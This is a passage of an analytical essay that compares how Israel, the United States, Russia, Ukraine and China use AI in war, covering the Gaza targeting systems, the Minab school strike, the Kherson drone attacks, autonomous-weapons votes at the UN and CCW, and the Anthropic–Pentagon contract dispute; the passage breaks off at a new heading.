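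These five states profess different values. Israel has a doctrine of purity of arms, the United States points to its military lawyers, and Ukraine presents itself as a democracy defending the law against an invader. In 2022 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lists "humanism" and "mercy" among Russia's traditional values, and China calls itself peaceful by tradition. Among the five, ratification of Additional Protocol I doesn't line up with democracy. Russia, Ukraine and China have ratified it, but Israel and the United States have not and accept its basic rules only as customary law.

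### Israel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender recommends people. The military has openly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

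Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software learned the characteristics of known militants, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with another militant. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

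The officers said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent were right. About two weeks into the war, the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the software had picked each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target entered his family's home, where the air force often bombed him.

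If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in just over 200 hours. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, rescue workers and people who shared a militant's name. Most of them were presumably men, so checking the target's sex would catch few of the mistakes.

The officers said the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. American commanders in 2003 had a seemingly similar limit, needing Rumsfeld's approval for strikes expected to kill more than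 30 civilians, but they sent him only about 50 such strikes, while the Israeli order applied to thousands of potential targets, including low-ranking fighters.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It told *The New York Times* that it had changed its rules after 7 October but that its methods complied with the law.

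In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. That is hard to reconcile with the military's claim that no system predicts who is a terrorist. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, which fits the military's account better. The remaining dispute is mainly about how carefully analysts checked each name, and the evidence against the military on that point comes largely from anonymous officers. Independent evidence supports the officers' account of the limits commanders set on acceptable civilian deaths. Those limits would have been just as deadly if analysts had written the target list by hand.

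Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025, without separating civilians from fighters. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database in May listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. If both counts are right, fighters named in the database made up about 17 percent of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and the true share of fighters is probably higher because an army can't identify every fighter it kills. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the dead were people Lavender had marked, or bystanders in buildings the Gospel had recommended as targets.

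Israel investigates its own forces, but few inquiries have led to punishment. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found reports of 52 cases that the military had investigated or promised to investigate between October 2023 and June 2025. In 46, the military found no fault or reported no outcome. The military acted much faster after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024. Within days, it published its findings and dismissed two officers. Six of the seven were foreigners from countries whose support Israel values, so the quick response fits Appel and Prorok's finding that outside partners can impose restraint.

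### The United States in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, began in 2017 as a project for searching drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a type of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and the software ranks candidates by importance and proposes which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to The Decoder, it also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, a job that military lawyers have traditionally done.

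Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts differ on how much it did in Iran. Klare writes that the combined system could generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarized documents, and that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over the limits the company set.

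American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). After 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, or about 340 a day. Israel said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its war in Gaza, or about 430 a day, in a territory less than 1/4,000 the size of Iran. The two campaigns moved at a similar pace, but a targeting error in Gaza was much more likely to hit civilians.

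Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran war as head of US Central Command, said that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said operators had very little time to check that each target was legitimate. He also thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, though the war was not won.

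Reviewers had reason to be careful with the software. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven identified less than 30 percent. These figures are at least two years old, and they measure only how well the software recognizes objects in images. If an old database lists a school as a military building, the software could recognize the building perfectly and still recommend it as a target.

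### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported the highest, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The best-documented count is by Airwars, a London research group. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, which reports the Airwars findings, also reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead. The count of 182 may therefore come from someone mistaking that total for the number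 of children.

The school building had once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between them, and the school got its own public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Satellite images showed the changes, and the school had had an online presence for years. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, still listed the building as part of the base in 2026.

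At least one American analyst had noticed the school by about 2019. A letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), citing press reports, says the analyst recorded this in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting the database. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) says the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. The no-strike list might have revealed the mistake, but Wes Bryant, a former official, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that cuts to the civilian-harm program had stopped work on updating it.

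Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases also carried more general warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. In their letter, the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

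Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the American target list over decades. They say the base was a fixed target chosen long in advance. They also say AI would probably have caught the error, because software can compare old and new satellite images and even an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials also told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Klare, however, writes that a preliminary assessment found the site had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor includes over-reliance on AI among the causes that news organizations have reported.

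These accounts are compatible if people made the original error and the software passed it on. Just Security suggests that Maven may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer looking at a ranked list may well assume that someone has checked each entry recently. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. AI also made the pace of the first day possible, but commanders chose that pace and bypassed the warnings.

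The strike probably broke the law even if nobody meant to hit a school. Just Security argues that commanders who fail to verify a fixed target with current data violate the duty to take precautions. American doctrine also requires current target data. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years, for example by using several intelligence sources, and suggests these safeguards may have broken down. A war crime generally requires intent, so Just Security thinks a military charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic. It assumes that no one had specifically warned commanders about the school. The warnings Cohen describes concerned the age of the data, so they strengthen the case for negligence but don't show intent.

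The Pentagon had evidence within a week that it was responsible for the Minab school strike. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A general from outside Central Command then led an inquiry and, according to lawmakers, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. By early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual full review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the general's inquiry replaced that review, but another source said both could have gone ahead at once and that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment.

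Congress has had little success getting the findings. In June senators tried to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted them, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). President Trump said that month that he didn't think the United States was responsible, but in July he said an American mistake was possible. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still hadn't released the report. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month.

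This delay bears on the accountability theory. If the administration held the report back because of the elections, it did expect voters to care about the children in Minab, but it responded by withholding information from voters, which is easier than preventing another mistake.

### Russian drones in Kherson

Russia's drone attacks on civilians in Kherson used far less AI than the Israeli and American campaigns, but their intent was much clearer. Russian forces left the city in November 2022 and now face it across the Dnipro River. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that their drones had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024 along more than 100 kilometers of the city's side of the river. In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to a stretch of more than 300 kilometers, where drones had killed over 200 civilians and injured about 2,000.

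The crews used small drones that dropped explosives or flew into their targets. They chased pedestrians, cyclists and cars, attacked ambulances, and sometimes returned to attack the people who arrived to help. Telegram channels with ties to the crews posted videos of the attacks and told residents to leave. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer.

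The commission could infer intent partly because the drones sent live video to their pilots, who could see the people they were choosing to kill. A pilot in Kherson could watch someone for much longer than the 20 seconds an officer in Gaza might spend on a name, and still attack. A rule that a human must approve every strike would not have protected these victims, because the pilots themselves chose to attack them.

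Russia is using more autonomy elsewhere. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound frightening, but its specialists had examined wrecked drones and described their computers and cameras. The commission did not attribute the Kherson attacks to autonomous targeting software.

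Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, denies that its forces target civilians, and did not answer the commission's requests for information. It has published no investigation into the Kherson attacks. Russia's war aims explain the campaign better than the values in Putin's decree do. Russia claimed to annex Kherson Province in September 2022, and Downes would expect an army that wants land to drive out the people who oppose it.

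### Ukraine's AI-guided drones

Ukraine uses AI mainly to keep its drones flying after Russia jams their radio signals. The pilot finds a target on video and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target's image and steers the drone for the last few hundred meters, even if the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

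With this kind of guidance, a person still selects the target. The laws of war require an attacker to call off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian, but a pilot who has lost contact with the drone can't do that. Contact is usually lost for only seconds, so the risk is small compared with that of a drone that searches an area by itself. Ukraine may have used drones of that kind too. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that Ukrainian forces had used Saker Scout drones on a small scale to find and attack targets without a pilot.

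The main published rules covering these drones are the general laws of war in Additional Protocol I and a 2017 Ukrainian defense ministry instruction. Practical limits have probably restrained the drones' use as much as these rules have. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of its targets because they are camouflaged. The article also cites the risk of collateral damage as a reason Ukrainian drone companies are cautious. They could become less cautious as the software improves.

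United Nations human rights monitors in Ukraine counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. They attributed 89 percent of the casualties to Russian forces. Most of the others were in Russian-occupied areas, where Ukrainian drones are the likely cause. The monitors have no access to those areas, so they have probably missed some of the harm Ukraine has done. The figures also don't separate AI-guided drones from ordinary ones.

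The UN commission tried to investigate Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians, but could not reach a conclusion. Russia gave it no access to the places concerned and did not answer its questions. Ukraine's prosecutors have overwhelmingly pursued Russian suspects. When Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, it used a clause to exempt its citizens from the court's war crimes jurisdiction for seven years.

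Ukraine appears more restrained than Russia, but its values are only one possible reason. It is fighting mostly on its own land, where the civilians its drones might hit are largely Ukrainian. It also depends on Western weapons and money, which it could lose by committing atrocities. Both facts would give its army good reasons to avoid attacking civilians in Kherson Province even if it cared only about winning.

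### China's missing record

China has repeatedly called for restraint in military AI, but it has no wartime record to compare with those of the other states. Its last large war was its 1979 invasion of Vietnam. In 2020 its soldiers fought Indian troops on their disputed border with clubs and stones. China's record therefore gives no reason to either trust or doubt its promises.

The nearest thing to evidence about China comes from policing. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the authorities have used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the documents call "education and training" and detained another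 706 on criminal charges. China's embassy in London called the documents fabricated. If they are genuine, officials acted within days against about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged. But detaining a country's own citizens is very different from bombing an enemy, so this alone is not enough to predict China's conduct in a war.

### What five cases can show

The differences among the wars make it very hard to isolate the effect of professed values.

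| War | Enemy and setting | Attacker's aim | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza | An armed group in crowded cities | Destroy Hamas and free hostages | Israel admitted foreign journalists only on military escorts |
| United States in Iran | A state with missiles and air defenses | Destroy Iran's military power | Iran cut the internet and kept most foreign journalists out |
| Russia in Kherson | A regular army across a river | Hold and extend annexed land | UN investigators could interview victims |
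| Ukraine against Russia | An invading army, mostly on Ukrainian soil | Drive out the invasion | Russia kept UN investigators out of the areas it held |

Civilian death counts can't settle the comparison. Hundreds of times as many people died in Gaza as in the Kherson drone attacks, but the Gaza figure covers a whole war and includes fighters, while the Kherson figure covers only civilians killed by one type of weapon along part of a front. Israel also fought among two million people who had almost nowhere to flee. Nobody knows how Russia would have fought in Gaza or how Israel would have fought across the Dnipro, so researchers can't rank the states by restraint. Reporting bias makes the comparison even harder, because Israeli officers and American officials could talk to journalists at much less risk than Russian drone pilots could.

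Testing whether professed values guarantee restraint is much easier than ranking states by restraint, because one clear failure refutes a guarantee. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that the Western alliance has long drawn strength from the conviction that law, democratic accountability and independent scrutiny limit its use of force. Yet officers approved a strike on a school in Minab using data about ten years out of date, after commanders had reportedly ignored warnings, and the public still hasn't seen the findings. The strike doesn't show that Americans wanted to kill children, but it does show that professing respect for law doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the target. Summers thinks Western militaries can't maintain their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments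 must stay with people.

Comparing a state with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other states. In 2003 Israel gave up a chance to kill most of Hamas's leaders to spare the families nearby. Twenty years later it reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter. Its soldiers had the same code of ethics both times, but the kind of war, the rules its commanders set, and the number of targets its software could supply had changed.

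## Do positions on autonomous weapons follow professed values?

Wars differ too much for researchers to rank states by how they fight, but votes can be compared because every government responds to the same text on the same day. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. If professed values shape states' positions on autonomous weapons, democracies and states that stress their respect for law should be the most willing to accept binding limits.

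Positions are weaker evidence of restraint than conduct. A state that can't build autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban, and one that rejects a treaty may still use the weapons carefully. The most informative positions are those of states that have the technology or could soon get it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft of a new protocol in 2027. Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead. His newsletter has the most detailed public account of the talks, but its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wanted a stronger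 result.

Most parties supported negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favor, including 70 of the CCW's parties, or 55 percent. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

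Russia used this power before the conference had an agenda. It wanted to restrict when observers could speak, mainly because the European Union, which attends as an observer, had used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings had ended without adopting their agendas because of the same demand. Ireland, Germany, Britain and the United States objected to Russia's conditions, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

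The United States was closer to Russia on the treaty itself. It preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still told states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer said the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will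 be binding.

Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement gives diplomats a task and a date, but it commits neither Russia nor the United States to anything they opposed, because each can still veto a binding protocol in 2028.

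### How states have voted

UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons don't bind states, and no state can veto them, so the votes show where more governments stand. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

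The 2026 text was stronger, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The same committee had approved the weaker 2025 text by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so support did not fall when the wording became tougher.

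The table compares nine states' votes in December 2025 with three things that might explain them. The military spending ranks are for 2024 and come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| State | Regime type | Vote | Among the 15 biggest military spenders? | Fought another state or a major war in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | Against | Yes | Yes |
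| Israel | Democracy | Against | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Autocracy | Against | Yes | Yes |
| China | Autocracy | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Iran | Autocracy | Abstained | No | Yes |
| Poland | Democracy | Abstained | Yes | No |
| India | Democracy (disputed) | For | Yes | Yes, for four days |
| Ukraine | Partly democratic | Neither against nor abstaining | Yes | Yes |
| Austria | Democracy | For | No | No |

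Regime type poorly predicts how all the states that voted cast their votes. V-Dem, which rates political systems, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024. Four of the democracies (Argentina, Israel, Poland and the United States), or 4.5 percent, opposed the resolution or abstained, as did nine of the autocracies, or 9.9 percent. The gap of about 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so the data are compatible with no difference. The resolution's sponsors were also politically mixed, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland as well as Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela.

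Military power predicts countries' positions on autonomous weapons much better than their professed values do. Six of the 15 biggest military spenders (40 percent) opposed the resolution or abstained, compared with 7 of the other 178 UN members (4 percent). None of the three biggest spenders, the United States, China and Russia, supported it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported the same division in Geneva, where most states favored a binding agreement but countries with the technology were reluctant.

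Among the 15 biggest spenders, though, regime type may matter. All three clear autocracies (China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) withheld support, while only three of the other twelve did. This is the best evidence in the votes for the argument from values, but it rests on three countries, and the counts don't control for other factors. A powerful democracy also gives up very little by supporting a nonbinding resolution.

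France and Britain behaved differently when a text concerned weapons they already had. On the same day in 2025, the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Nine states voted against the resolution, including six of the nine that have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. These votes don't show that the six want machines to launch nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of that decision. But those three would not support a demand from other states that they do so.

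Involvement in war is an imperfect guide to a state's position on autonomous weapons. All six states that voted against the December 2025 resolution had recently fought abroad or helped someone who did. North Korea had sent troops to fight for Russia, Belarus had let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory, and Burundi had soldiers in eastern Congo. But India voted for the resolution and Pakistan has called for binding rules since 2013, even though the two countries had fought each other that May. Ukraine was in a far bigger war than most of the opponents, and it did not vote against the resolution or abstain. It has a reason to oppose limits, because it relies on drones for its defense, and a reason to support them, because the Russian army is adding autonomy to its own drones.

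European countries were also divided, but unevenly. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the push for a treaty, and Norway called for a strong negotiating mandate. Poland was the only European Union member to abstain in 2025. It borders Russia and was leaving the landmine ban at the time, so it may have wanted to stay free to use autonomous weapons. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in a similar position but did not abstain.

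### Governments that changed their votes

India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and for the one in 2025. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed those that followed. Neither country switched between democracy and autocracy during that time, so regime type can't explain the reversals.

India's position probably changed less than its vote. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and said the CCW was still the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". India can veto any decision there. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists India with Israel, Russia and the United States among the countries that had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty.

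The American reversal followed a change of president. The Biden administration also opposed a binding treaty, but it promoted voluntary rules and voted for resolutions that kept the discussion going. The Trump administration has been less willing to do either. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a nonbinding declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. An ally relying on the American votes of 2023 and 2024 would have expected the United States to support international rules more than it did.

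### What national rules allow

The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces use them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

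Officials disagree about which weapons such rules should cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has shown that "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them. The current American definition is fairly broad, covering any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself.

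China's definition is far narrower. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it said the weapons of concern have five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. That year China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development.

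China's definition has a loophole, because a weapon seems to need all five features to meet it. A drone that hunts people by itself but has an off switch would fall outside the definition, and so would one that attacks only targets matching a stored profile. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and might attack their own soldiers, so China would give up almost nothing by renouncing such weapons. In 2022 China added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which humans can suspend at any time and which comply with the laws of war.

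The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly and permits many of them. China condemns them but defines them so narrowly that its condemnation covers few real weapons. Despite the different political language, the two sets of rules would allow many of the same systems.

Their leaders' statements leave just as much room. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control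 of military SI* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This phrase covers AI in general, not military decisions specifically. Trump said the two sides needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Even if both governments had signed Bessent's version, they might not have had to change any weapons. American officials could say that a commander who activates a drone is involved in its decisions, and Chinese officials could say the same of an operator with an off switch. The 2024 promise was much narrower, but it named a particular decision, and each government put it in writing.

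### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Professed limits can also differ within one country. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms of use restricted how the military could use its model, Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to nearly all military uses but wanted to keep two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

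Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that they might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He also wrote that AI should help the United States and other democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

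Both sides thus professed support for democracy and said they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. They disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a say in lawful military operations, which is a strong argument in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's main rule on them is a directive that the Pentagon can change on its own, whereas a limit in a contract would have lasted until both parties agreed to drop it.

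Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. He threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to invoke a law that could compel it to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. American forces were still using Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

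Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement protected the same principles. It published a clause under which its AI would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive does not require a human to approve each strike, this clause allows more than Anthropic's exception would have, and it would allow still more if the Pentagon loosened the directive. A supplier's refusal also restrains a government much less when a competitor is ready to replace it.

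Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. The Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. The rulings left Anthropic free to work with other federal agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

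## Can one side be trusted with autonomous weapons?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should limit American weapons, but both assumed that the world is safer if the United States has better military AI than its rivals. Officials and executives in many countries believe the same about their own side, for quite different reasons.

### Who makes the claim

Lieutenant General Richard Moore, who was in charge of plans and programs for the US Air Force, gave a religious reason. At a think tank event in July 2023, he said that American society is "Judeo-Christian" and has "a moral compass", and that not everybody does (Defense One, 2023). Experts objected that people from many religious and ethical traditions can work on the dilemmas AI raises (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Moore later clarified that the Air Force would not let AI act unless it was sure the result fitted American values,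 and that he didn't expect potential adversaries to take the same position. He did not explain in either remark how a religious heritage would change what an officer does with a list of targets.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had given a stronger reason in 2015 to expect the two sides to differ. He said authoritarian governments see their own people as the weak link in a military, so they will prefer full automation, as Soviet planners did. But armies also automate because enemies jam their radio signals or people react too slowly, and those pressures affect democracies too. American and Chinese rules already permit many of the same weapons.

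In its 2022 defense AI strategy, Britain promised to use AI responsibly and warned that adversaries might use it in ways Britain considers unacceptable. The German company Helsing, which makes AI-guided attack drones, says its technology exists to protect democracies. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The same day, two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

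Rival governments each claim to have good intentions. China's 2019 defense white paper says the country will never seek hegemony or spheres of influence as earlier great powers did. In September 2017, President Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that Russia would share its knowledge with everyone if it led. He invaded Ukraine less than five years later. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has repeatedly called his country's army the most moral in the world. These claims can't all be true, and an outsider can't tell from the statements alone which to believe.

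### Restraint, relative restraint and victory

A government that asks to be trusted with autonomous weapons may mean that it will use them with restraint, that it will show more restraint than its rival, or only that the world will be better off if it wins. People often confuse these claims, although any of them can be true while the others are false.

Summers describes the Western alliance as promising restraint, and outsiders can test such a promise by looking at one state's conduct. Moore's claim is comparative, so testing it requires comparing two states in similar wars. An army can be more restrained than its enemy and still be careless enough to endanger people living under its drones.

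The claim about victory concerns what happens after the war. The Allied victory in 1945 ended Nazi rule over much of Europe, and it was far better than the alternative even though the Allies had burned dozens of cities. Amodei's case for democratic superiority is mostly of this kind, since he worries above all about a world in which dictatorships control the most powerful AI. The claim about victory is perhaps the most persuasive of the three, but it doesn't predict how the better side will fight or justify every method that side might use. George Bell, an Anglican bishop, wanted Hitler defeated but still condemned the bombing of German cities in a speech to the House of Lords in February 1944.

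Believing that one's own side must win can even weaken restraint, because it can make almost any attack seem justified. The argument also assumes that the winner will remain a democracy. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei pointed out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit on repression. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power by force would benefit in the same way.

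### Soldiers who refuse

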